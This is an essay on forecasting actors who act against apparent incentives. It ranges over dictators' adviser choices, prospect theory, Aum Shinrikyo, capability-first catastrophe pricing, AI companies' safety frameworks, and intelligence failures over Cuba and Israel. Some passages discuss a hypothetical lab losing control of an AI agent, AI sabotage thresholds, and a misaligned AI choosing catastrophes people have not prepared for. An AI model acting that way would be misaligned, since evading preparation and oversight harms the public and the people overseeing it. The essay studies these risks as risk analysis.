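A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. An able adviser lets a disastrous plan through 10% of the time and has a 5% chance of joining a coup. For a loyal but less able adviser, the figures are 40% and 1%. If a disastrous plan does the ruler 10 units of harm and losing power does him *S* units, his expected harm is 1 + 0.05*S* with the able adviser and 4 + 0.01*S* with the loyal one, so the loyal adviser is the better choice whenever *S* is above 75. A ruler who could retire in comfort might put *S*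 at 50 and choose the able adviser. One who has killed opponents and expects the same treatment might put it at 200 and choose the loyal one. That choice is in his interest overall, even though it quadruples the chance that a disastrous plan goes ahead.

Much of this is visible from outside. In the Niskanen Center interview *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism*, the political scientist Erica Frantz says that rulers who hold power personally often choose badly because they have purged anyone who might tell them the truth. Analysts can track purges and promotions. They can also look at the type of regime, since *Authoritarian Politics in the Modern World* links the quality of the information a dictator gets to whether a professional military, a party or neither governs. The *Foreign Affairs* essay recommends listing the mistakes an adversary could make and watching for signs of each,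 such as troops moving into offensive positions or a country stockpiling food and oil.

But one of the essay's main examples is only partly about irrationality. In 1989, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein would not attack Kuwait because he needed to rebuild his army and pay off his debts from the war with Iran. They were right about the debts, but Saddam saw Kuwait's oil as the only way to pay them, and he invaded in 1990. He wrongly expected little opposition from abroad, but he was weighing costs and benefits.

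Bueno de Mesquita, whose forecasting model also starts from what individual players want, would go further. He and Alastair Smith discuss their theory of how leaders stay in power in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* and in a book subtitled *Why Bad Behavior Is Almost Always Good Politics*. If they are right, some apparent blunders serve the ruler at the country's expense, and an analyst could have predicted them by considering the ruler's interests. The *Foreign Affairs* essay also gives no count of how often forecasts fail for autocracies and for democracies, so its claim that autocrats are harder to predict rests on the mechanism and a handful of cases.

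### Gambling to avoid a loss

Leaders with accurate information may still take risks that an outsider would expect them to refuse. Prospect theory, published by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, holds that people choosing between risky options judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. As a result, people often gamble to escape a certain loss, though they would turn down a similar gamble if they could have a certain gain instead.

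Suppose a leader can either accept a certain loss of 50 or take a gamble with a 60% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 60 on average, so a leader who cared only about averages would accept the loss of 50. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the certain loss causes about 7.1 units of pain and the gamble causes an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the leader gambles. If the satisfaction from gains also grows with their square root, the leader would take a certain gain of 50 over a 60% chance of gaining 100. The square root makes the arithmetic easy but bends the curve more than experiments usually find. The example also leaves out the theory's account of how people weigh probabilities.

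Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that states are much more likely to go to war because they fear what will happen if they don't than because victory attracts them. He pointed out that the reasons are political as well as psychological, since the public turns against a government more easily for giving something up than for failing to expand. In 1941, Japan could have avoided war with the United States only by giving up its domination of China, which its leaders equated with giving up national survival. They overestimated their chances, but Jervis thought they might have attacked even without expecting to win. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, promised six months to a year of victories but had no confidence in the outcome if the war lasted two or three years.

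These cases don't prove that prospect theory is right, because ordinary calculation can lead to the same choice. Fearon's declining state attacks without any special aversion to losses. Jervis himself noted that a state can reasonably fight against poor odds if victory would bring a lot and defeat would be little worse than conceding. To tell the explanations apart, an analyst would need a case in which a state fought even though fighting was clearly worse on average than conceding, but leaders rarely leave records precise enough to show that.

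Forecasters can still use the theory by asking what a leader already regards as theirs. A company that is used to leading its industry may see second place as a loss and take large risks to avoid it, while a newcomer would be pleased with second place and avoid risks. Jervis thought a state was especially likely to strike if it believed it could win now, would be weaker later and had little hope of an acceptable deal. He also suspected that leaders without a good option exaggerate their chances of victory to convince themselves that they have one. The political scientist Dominic Tierney (2024) expects fatalism, the belief that events are out of one's control, to be more common when leaders face a bad outcome, such as a war, and when they think the outcome is near.

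### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Some actors have aims that most analysts would never think of. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. According to *The Aum Shinrikyo Report*, a short assessment hosted by the University of Southern California, the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, combined Buddhist meditation and Hindu ideas about karma with a belief in Armageddon and in a paradise on earth that would follow the "purification of humanity". His first followers came from his yoga and meditation classes. Many wanted spiritual answers they had not found in a society focused on professional success, and believed Asahara was enlightened.

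Asahara prophesied a catastrophic war that his faithful followers would survive. He also came to teach that killing people could save them from a worse rebirth. For someone who believed this, weapons that could kill many people had a place in the plan for salvation. Aum also had more ordinary motives. After all its candidates lost in Japan's 1990 general election, it grew more hostile to the rest of society. By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid its premises, so the group probably also hoped to disrupt the investigation.

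Aum's doctrine treated the deaths as a benefit. An analyst looking for political advantage, such as publicity, recruits or concessions, would have missed this and concluded that the attack made no sense. Killing commuters in the country's capital was likely to turn the public against Aum and bring in the police, as it did. Kent relied on internal debate to restrain leaders, but this restraint was also weak in Aum because members regarded the man proposing the plan as enlightened.

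Aum's doctrine alone would not have been enough to forecast an attack, because most groups that expect the end of the world never attack anyone. The group's earlier use of chemical and biological weapons was a stronger warning. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes those earlier attacks as less well known than the one in Tokyo. An analyst could also have watched for violence against critics, and for teaching that gave members an active part in bringing about the end of the world.

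Some people may also have drawn too broad a lesson from the Aum case. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, found that years later security services and policymakers still treated Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. Jervis had written that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes," and warned that a single traumatic event can make leaders see the same danger everywhere.

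### Which errors, by whom and how often

People who trust incentives reply that "people are irrational" is no help in forecasting by itself, because it could explain an attack, a surrender or a decision to wait. The same is true of emotions. The *Foreign Affairs* essay accepts that fear can make one leader flee and another fight, so learning that a leader is afraid may not change the forecast. A useful theory of error has to identify a sign that appears more often before the event than at other times.

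Suppose that rulers of a certain kind attack a neighbour in 2% of years. They purge their senior advisers before 60% of attacks, but in only 10% of years without an attack. In 1,000 such years there would be 20 attacks, 12 after a purge, and 98 purges that no attack followed. The chance of an attack after a purge would therefore be 12 in 110, or about 11%, compared with 2% overall. If purges were just as common in peaceful years as before attacks, the chance would stay at 2%. Even a good warning sign can leave an attack unlikely, so an analyst who sees one has reason to keep the scenario but not to expect it.

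Nobody has good figures of this kind for most of the mechanisms. Jervis pointed out that historians study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and leaders who stayed at peace may have misread each other just as badly as those who fought. It is also hard to show that a leader was wrong. Someone who says that an attack is 90% likely may still have been right if no attack comes. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) examines similar difficulties in identifying misperceptions and working out whether they caused a war.

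The evidence therefore supports a modest case against the filter. Kent may be right that no method can predict a particular dramatic mistake, but an analyst who sees that a ruler has removed critics, or that an organisation has rehearsed only one response, can still assign a higher probability to some kind of mistake. Gleditsch (2022), reflecting on the forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine, likewise suggests that thinking about how leaders make decisions could improve predictions.

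Jervis advised writing down in advance what evidence would count for and against a theory. An analyst who thinks OpenBrain's chief executive hears only good news about Agent-4 should expect staff who raise concerns to lose influence, and the board to receive no dissenting reports. If the chief executive promotes those staff and sends their warnings to the board, the analyst should drop the theory and lower their estimate of the chance that OpenBrain carries on by mistake.

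## The case for judging scenarios by capability and harm

Predicting whether an actor will follow its incentives or blunder requires knowing something about that actor. In some of the scenarios that worry AI forecasters most, nobody has that knowledge. The attacker may be a small group that no intelligence service has noticed, or an AI system whose goals its own makers cannot confirm. Some risk analysts therefore first ask what someone could do with current or near-future capabilities, and how much harm it would cause. They consider motive later, when they estimate how likely the scenario is, or not at all.

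The argument for judging capability and harm first is strongest when a capability is spreading. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic risks from AI, takes up the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky's point that there is little overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one. An AI system that could stand in for an expert would give people with the motive the skills they lack.

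Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups could carry out such an attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1% a year. If AI raises the number of able groups to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to nearly 10%. An analyst could correctly say of any one group that it almost certainly won't attack, but "nobody would want that" has to be true of all 2,000. If Karnofsky is right, the newly able groups are also more willing to attack than the old ones, so 10% is too low.

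### Small chances that analysts round to zero

Intelligence analysts use high-impact, low-probability analysis to examine scenarios they would otherwise dismiss. They take an event that they consider unlikely but that would have grave consequences, and work through how it could happen. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual of analytic methods, classes this as a contrarian technique, along with devil's advocacy. *High-Impact Low-Probability Analysis*, a set of notes on the method, lists Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that analysts had thought improbable. The list can't show that the analysts' odds were wrong, because it leaves out all the improbable events that never happened. It does show that people can be badly unprepared for an event even if analysts were right to call it unlikely.

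An analyst using the technique on OpenBrain would assume that the managers have already lost control of Agent-4 and then reconstruct how it happened, including which safeguard failed and what an observer could have noticed a month earlier. The analyst would have to explain why the managers carried on, but would treat this as one step in the path rather than a test the story must pass. This would produce a list of warning signs even if the analyst still put the chance of losing control at 2%.

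In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, planners rank their options by estimating the probability and impact of each outcome. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on the use of fictional scenarios in security planning, argues that this method overlooks very unlikely events when people round very small probabilities down to zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the US aviation regulator had warnings that attackers might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they "found the plot highly unlikely".

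A 0.1% annual chance of losing $1 trillion costs $1 billion a year on average, the same as a 10% annual chance of losing $10 billion. An analyst who rounds 0.1% down to zero leaves out the larger disaster while still counting the smaller one. A more careful analyst could avoid this mistake and still use cost-benefit methods. Another of Montgomery and Nelson's objections is harder to answer. They think the probabilities of different outcomes in AI-based conflict are nearly impossible to calculate, and an analyst who can't tell 0.1% from 0.001% doesn't know whether the average loss is $1 billion a year or $10 million.

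They see some promise in what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which focuses on impacts and sets probabilities aside. In the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, American policymakers worked through a smallpox attack and learned that hospitals had no capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy. These lessons would hold whoever had released the virus, and most would hold for a natural epidemic.

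Montgomery and Nelson also want scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible, and to avoid relying on breakthroughs or on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. In 2020, a strict reading of this rule would have excluded an AI system that could invent and carry out attacks on well-defended computer networks when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a level defined partly by this ability. Analysts who consider only familiar technology can exclude a scenario as completely as those who find its motives implausible.

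### Pricing an attack that has never happened

In a scenario that the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme gave to insurers, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Officials specified the size of the bomb, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods at the edge of the contaminated zone. They asked each insurer to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. No such attack had ever happened anywhere. In the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the officials don't name a bomber or give a motive, and an insurer can count the insured offices downwind without knowing either.

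Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, regularly and on a larger scale. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An unimagined catastrophe becomes an imagined one when somebody describes it in enough detail, and an observed one when it happens. An institution that learns only from experience has to wait for the disaster, and is prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened.

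Their process runs in rounds:

1. A team of narrators writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters, whose profession is pricing insurance risks, estimates how likely the story is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any catastrophes that have happened in the meantime.
4. The agency in charge combines the estimates into a total, publishes the story and the figures, and commissions the next story.

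In one of their sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities close the subway. The detail lets an underwriter count the victims. It also helps with prevention, because Carpenter and colleagues look for stories with at least one point where a different action by a person or machine would have averted the loss. Here that point could be the terrorist's request to the AI system. If the developer watched for such requests and alerted the security agencies, the agencies could monitor laboratories and warn passengers.

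The Atlanta exercise is mainly meant to estimate losses, so it can ignore motive entirely. Carpenter and colleagues also ask for a probability, and an underwriter can't put a probability on the subway attack without some view of how many people would want to commit it. In this second step, incentives act as a soft filter, which can lower the price an underwriter puts on a scenario but can't stop anyone from writing it.

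### Why narrators should not set the odds

Someone who has spent weeks devising a catastrophe is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues separate the two jobs so that the underwriters can read each story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. The separation probably also helps the narrators. If they had to defend the odds, they would be tempted to leave out any story that colleagues might call far-fetched. That would restore the hard filter, because stories would be excluded before anyone had estimated their probability.

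Carpenter and colleagues examine what happens if this safeguard fails. They define a red line event as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI adoption. If narrators and underwriters are both too anxious, they can trigger a red line by mistake, and an analyst who had never speculated would have given better advice. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when each estimate has more weight in the average. An estimate that is $10 billion too high raises the average by $5 billion after two rounds, but by only $500 million after twenty.

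Carpenter and colleagues favour "thick" stories, rich in causes and possible countermeasures. But Montgomery and Nelson warn that adding events to a scenario makes it seem more likely, although each added condition can only make it less likely. If a nerve agent attack on some subway has a 1% chance, and half of such attacks would be in New York, the New York story has a 0.5% chance. Setting it in the morning rush hour lowers the figure again. Underwriters can make this error even if they are independent of the narrators, because they read the same vivid details. They could reduce it by pricing the whole class of attacks before they read the story.

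Independence also doesn't help if both teams have the same blind spots. Carpenter and colleagues accept that narrators may favour dramatic events, or events that resemble ones they already know, and recommend using diverse teams and auditing how narrators choose their stories.

### The cost of ignoring a scenario

The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If one kind of catastrophe arrives at an average rate of λ a year and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. Analysts who do no organised speculation may still think of it by chance, with probability π. On average, they count πλξ of this loss and miss (1 − π)λξ.

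A catastrophe that happens once a century and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. Analysts with a one in five chance of thinking of it count $100 million of that on average and miss $400 million. A hard filter reduces that chance to zero for every scenario it deletes, so an analyst whose filter deletes this one misses the full $500 million.

Ignoring the scenario also makes annual losses look less variable than they are. If each catastrophe costs exactly $50 billion, the variance of annual losses is λξ² and the standard deviation is $5 billion, ten times the average loss. With π at one in five, the apparent standard deviation falls to about $2.2 billion. A government that set its reserves by that figure would hold too little.

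Organised speculation is less useful if people would soon have thought of the scenario anyway. Carpenter and colleagues therefore advise continuing only while the better estimates and ideas for prevention from the next round are worth more than the work of writing and assessing its scenarios.

Their conclusion that speculation improves risk estimates follows largely from their assumptions. They measure the error of an analyst who doesn't speculate against the underwriters' estimate, and assume that this analyst cannot produce a better one. They let the underwriters misjudge the size of a loss, but only with errors that average out to zero. If the underwriters instead consistently overstated the risk threefold, they would report $1.5 billion a year in the example and be wrong by $1 billion, while an analyst who ignored the catastrophe would be wrong by only $500 million. Nobody could tell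 which was closer, because the event has never happened.

The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues point out that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and that a power grid failure could spread to transport and finance. They add that a misaligned AI system might learn which catastrophes people have prepared for and choose a different one. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for institutions to pool what they know. However long the process runs, the total leaves out catastrophes nobody has imagined, so the analyst still needs a residual category. A long list of catastrophes with estimates attached could make analysts overconfident that little is missing.

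### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies don't price catastrophes in this way, but their safety frameworks, the public policies in which they explain how they will manage extreme risks, also start from capability. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says that an AI model calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions:

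- There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- The company can measure the capability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

None of the conditions is about whether anyone would want to cause the harm. OpenAI adds that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

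Each tracked area has a High threshold, at which the company requires stronger security, and a Critical threshold, at which it requires safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The thresholds for AI research don't involve an attacker. A model reaches Critical there if, for example, it sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

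OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a threshold can draw attention to a danger without any theory of motive, while leaving the company considerable freedom over what to do next. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, without needing to know who might misuse the model. The 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI, which had only failed to rule the level out, chose a narrower pause.

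Motives enter these policies when a company decides whom to defend against, because it has to judge who would try to cause harm as well as who could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has one threshold for AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another for AI that helps a well-funded team make new ones. Anthropic says it means teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". Its recommended level of security also depends on which threat actors are strongest and most plausible.

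Anthropic treats its own systems and staff differently, and doesn't exempt them for good intentions. Its threshold for misaligned AI applies once a system could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences "if directed toward this goal", whether or not the system is inclined to. Evidence about the system's inclinations comes later, as part of the argument that it is safe. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use.

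Incentives most affect what Anthropic is willing to promise. Under its previous policy, the company committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, it has presented the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the main justification is a collective action problem, in which less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others did not. The company's commitments therefore depend partly on a forecast of what rivals would want, even though its thresholds are based on what AI systems can do.

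Capabilities can be hard to assess too. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Capabilities are still easier to assess than motives, though only by degree, because a company can run tests on its own model but cannot test a stranger's intentions.

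*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they focused on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the terms of *Dark Speculation*, they prepare for a few imagined catastrophes and have no regular way of adding to the list. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit on the probability and size of a loss, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

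Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their grading also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the risk each threat still poses with the company's safeguards in place, which is closer to what an underwriter would produce.

### Kent's objection to worst-case estimates

Starting from capability and harm risks producing the kind of worst-case estimate that Kent warned would make readers stop listening or panic. He also understood why estimators are tempted to write one, since nobody can accuse them of complacency and congressional investigators will find little to blame them for.

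Montgomery and Nelson give two examples that support Kent. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios produced at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was highly unlikely. Preparing for surprise encouraged planners to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental use more likely. Their other example is the "one percent doctrine", the principle that officials should treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. They link it to the excessive fear of Iraq's weapons programmes. Treating a 1% threat as certain multiplies its expected harm by a hundred but doesn't change the downsides of acting against it.

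Defenders of the capability-first approach can reply that these planners overlooked how underwriters assess risk. Kent objected to a list in which every danger had the same standing, but an analyst can rank scenarios by estimating the expected loss from each, as an underwriter would. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
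| Criminals use a stolen AI model for mass fraud | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Attackers shut down a national power grid | 1% | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| A group releases an AI-designed pathogen | 0.01% | $20 trillion | $2 billion |

The pathogen ranks first by worst-case loss, but by average loss the attack on the grid ranks first and the pathogen ties with fraud. A minister reading the table can see that the pathogen is improbable and why it is listed, and the analyst can use a separate rule to decide when a scenario is small enough to drop.

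But the ranking depends most on the probabilities, which are the numbers the underwriters know least about. If the chance of the pathogen is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, its average loss is $20 billion and it returns to the top of the ranking. Someone who distrusts the estimate can at least see which figure to dispute, which they couldn't do with a bare list of dangers.

Pricing fails if an analyst gives human extinction an unlimited cost, because even a minute probability then outweighs every benefit of AI. Carpenter and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that regulators should not impose the strictest rules just because someone in an exercise imagined the end of the world, and that any such exercise should include humanity's likely best response. Their answer to Kent is still mostly a proposal. The Atlanta exercise estimates losses but not their probabilities, and they present no record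 of underwriters pricing AI catastrophes. They suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

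## Cuba, Israel and Ukraine: actions judged too costly to happen

Intelligence services write their forecasts down, and governments tend to investigate the bad ones, so historians can see in some detail how an incentive filter fails. Over Cuba in 1962, Israel in 1973 and 2023, and Ukraine in 2022, analysts argued that an adversary would hold back because it would lose too much by acting, and the adversary acted. These cases show which step in the reasoning went wrong and how much of the error anyone could have noticed at the time, but not how often such forecasts succeed, since the cases are famous because the forecasts failed.

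### The estimate of 19 September 1962

In July 1962 the Soviet Union began sending more ships to Cuba than ever before, many of them carrying arms. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island, and officials in Washington wanted to know whether nuclear missiles would follow. Sherman Kent's board answered in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a formal estimate that the intelligence agencies approved on 19 September.

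The drafters believed that Moscow was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They accepted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking far more risk than Soviet leaders had taken so far. They thought a submarine base was more likely.

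Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review for the agency's director, quotes a passage in which the drafters had considered why Soviet planners might want missiles in Cuba. The missiles would make up for the small number that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and defying the Americans so openly might also be worth a good deal "if they could get away with it". The drafters judged that Soviet leaders would almost certainly conclude that they could not.

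The drafters' argument depended on four premises: the Soviet Union wanted to keep Castro in power, nuclear missiles might provoke an American attack that would remove him, Soviet leaders knew this, and they did not take risks of that size. The first two still seem sound. Kennedy's government responded with a naval blockade and prepared for air strikes. The forecast failed because of the drafters' assumptions about Soviet beliefs and caution.

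Both assumptions were familiar by then. An earlier estimate, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Caribbean security, had called Soviet bases in the region unlikely because their value would probably not "override the risks involved". According to Lehman, the agencies agreed again on 1 August 1962 that the Soviets would almost certainly never intend to endanger themselves for Cuba's sake. Kent recalled that the September estimate called missiles in Cuba "highly unlikely", so on paper it was a soft filter that treated the deployment as improbable but possible.

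### McCone's dissent

The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with his own analysts, mostly by cable while on his honeymoon in France. He later listed his warnings by date in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*. On 10 August, he suggested to senior officials that the cargoes, which no one had yet identified, might include medium-range missiles. On 23 August, at a meeting with President Kennedy, he asked why Cuba needed so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they were there to help hide something else.

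McCone added in his cables that the air defences seemed to exceed what Moscow had given most of its satellite states, and that spending so much on secrecy made little sense on an island that still let refugees leave and foreigners visit. He had seen American missile sites in Britain and Italy, and could imagine a Soviet unit becoming operational within hours of clearing a site and pouring a small concrete pad. Nobody would see this happen if the air defences had already stopped American flights.

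According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these cables, the analysts replied that they had considered the idea but thought other explanations of the air defences more reasonable. They did not believe that the Soviet Union would risk provoking an American military response. McCone objected again the day after the agencies approved the estimate. He wrote that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to get a missile base because it would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position in every other dispute.

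McCone also reasoned from motives. According to another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, he had argued on 10 August that "the Soviets will not let Cuba fail". The main difference was that the analysts used past Soviet policy to infer what Moscow would probably do next, while McCone started with something expensive that Moscow was already doing and asked what aim would make it worth the money.

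His argument was good but far from decisive, because the Soviet Union was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq. Suppose an analyst had given nuclear missiles in Cuba a 5% chance, and thought the Soviets were three times as likely to install anti-aircraft missiles there if nuclear missiles were coming as if they were not. Seeing the anti-aircraft missiles would raise the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. That is too low to predict nuclear missiles but high enough to justify an urgent search for them.

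### What the analysts could have known

Almost no direct evidence existed by 19 September. Lehman worked out that the first large pieces of missile equipment probably reached Cuba on 7 or 8 September, and that a spy plane could not have photographed them at the San Cristóbal sites before the 17th. Cuban refugees and agents had been reporting missiles for years, but all 211 such reports in the CIA's files from before 1962 were false or mistook something else for missiles. Kent wrote that the agency's inspector general later found eight reports that could be related to the real missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived before the estimate went out.

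The analysts had evidence against their premise about Soviet caution, which relied on Moscow's "practice to date". Lehman criticised them for giving too little weight to the speed of the shipments and to the strong likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. In earlier programmes Moscow had delivered weapons slowly while it trained local crews, but it had already broken with that practice a month before in Indonesia. During Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Moscow sped up its deliveries and let Soviet crews take six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The danger was far smaller than in Cuba, but Soviet leaders had accepted some risk of fighting an American ally over something that was not vital to them.

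By about 1 October, eyewitness reports of equipment being moved had drawn the CIA's attention to San Cristóbal, and a U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October. Much of the delay came from officials' fear of losing an aircraft. One U-2 had flown over Soviet territory on 30 August and another had been lost over China on 8 September, so officials routed the next flights over Cuba away from known anti-aircraft sites. Lehman found no sign that anyone had used the estimate to argue against flying. He saw the estimate more as a symptom of Washington's lack of urgency than as a cause.

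### Kent's defence and Smith's reply

In his later defence of the estimate, Kent wrote that the analysts had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the Soviet retreat on 28 October, which he thought showed that the analysts had judged the American mood correctly and Khrushchev had not. Kent speculated that Soviet leaders had seen weakness in the way Washington accepted setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos. He also wondered whether they had neglected their ambassador's reports about American feeling because they trusted stolen secrets more.

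In *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the same CIA journal 43 years later, Smith (2007) replied that the analysts had relied on an assumption they never examined, namely that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro's revolution. The drafters wrote only that the Soviets "evidently" recognised that an offensive base might provoke American intervention. Smith found no indication in Kent's article that anyone had challenged this assumption. If the analysts had, they could have told readers that the forecast depended on it, and the American government might have told Moscow more plainly how it felt. Smith conceded that challenging the assumption might not have changed the analysts' view of Khrushchev.

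The other premise Smith identified is probably more important. Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles once they were operational. He could therefore have known exactly how angry Americans were and still gone ahead if he thought his forces could finish the work in secret. Suppose he valued success at 10 and early discovery at −20. If *s* is the chance of finishing unseen, the plan is worth 10*s* − 20(1 − *s*), which is positive whenever *s* is above two thirds. The analysts concentrated on how the United States would react to missiles, but they also needed to estimate how likely Moscow thought Americans were to find out too late, a possibility McCone kept raising.

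Smith cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, not weak, and wanted above all to save Cuba from invasion. If so, Kent's speculation about American weakness was wrong, and the analysts correctly identified Khrushchev's main aim but misjudged how he would pursue it. How far Khrushchev was mistaken is also debatable. He withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He did fairly well by the aim the analysts attributed to him, although he came close to nuclear war.

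### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Going into the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and disable the Israeli air force at its bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed the war, called this belief "the conception". Egypt's leaders had in fact thought this way after their defeat in 1967, and Israel had learned of it from an excellent source. Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so the analysts judged war unlikely.

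But President Anwar Sadat had changed the plan about a year earlier. He settled for a limited war to force a new round of diplomacy over the territory Egypt had lost. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles, which it could do without defeating the Israeli air force. The analysts wrongly assumed that Sadat wanted a full-scale war, which they correctly judged Egypt could not win.

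Israel had plenty of warning. Egypt and Syria massed troops on both fronts. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that Egypt's military exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of both countries. On 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, military intelligence acknowledged that the deployments along the canal looked like preparations for an offensive. It still rated the probability of war as low because it believed Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces.

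The commission blamed the intelligence chiefs for holding on to the conception. This kind of rule is especially hard to correct, because once analysts believe that an enemy is waiting for something it doesn't have, they will read any preparation as an exercise or a bluff. Analysts should have given the most weight to the departure of the Soviet families, because Moscow was unlikely to evacuate them for an exercise and was in a better position than Israel to know what Egypt and Syria intended.

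In February 2025 the Israeli military published its own inquiry into the attack of 7 October 2023 by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza. According to the inquiry, officers had firmly believed that Hamas was deterred, preferred quiet and better economic conditions to another war, and could not carry out a large ground attack in any case. Thousands of attackers crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

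Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for an attack of this kind more than a year earlier, but treated it as an aspiration. According to a late 2023 report in *The New York Times*, an analyst warned in July of that year that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. The night before the attack, officers noticed that people in Gaza had switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but found less alarming explanations.

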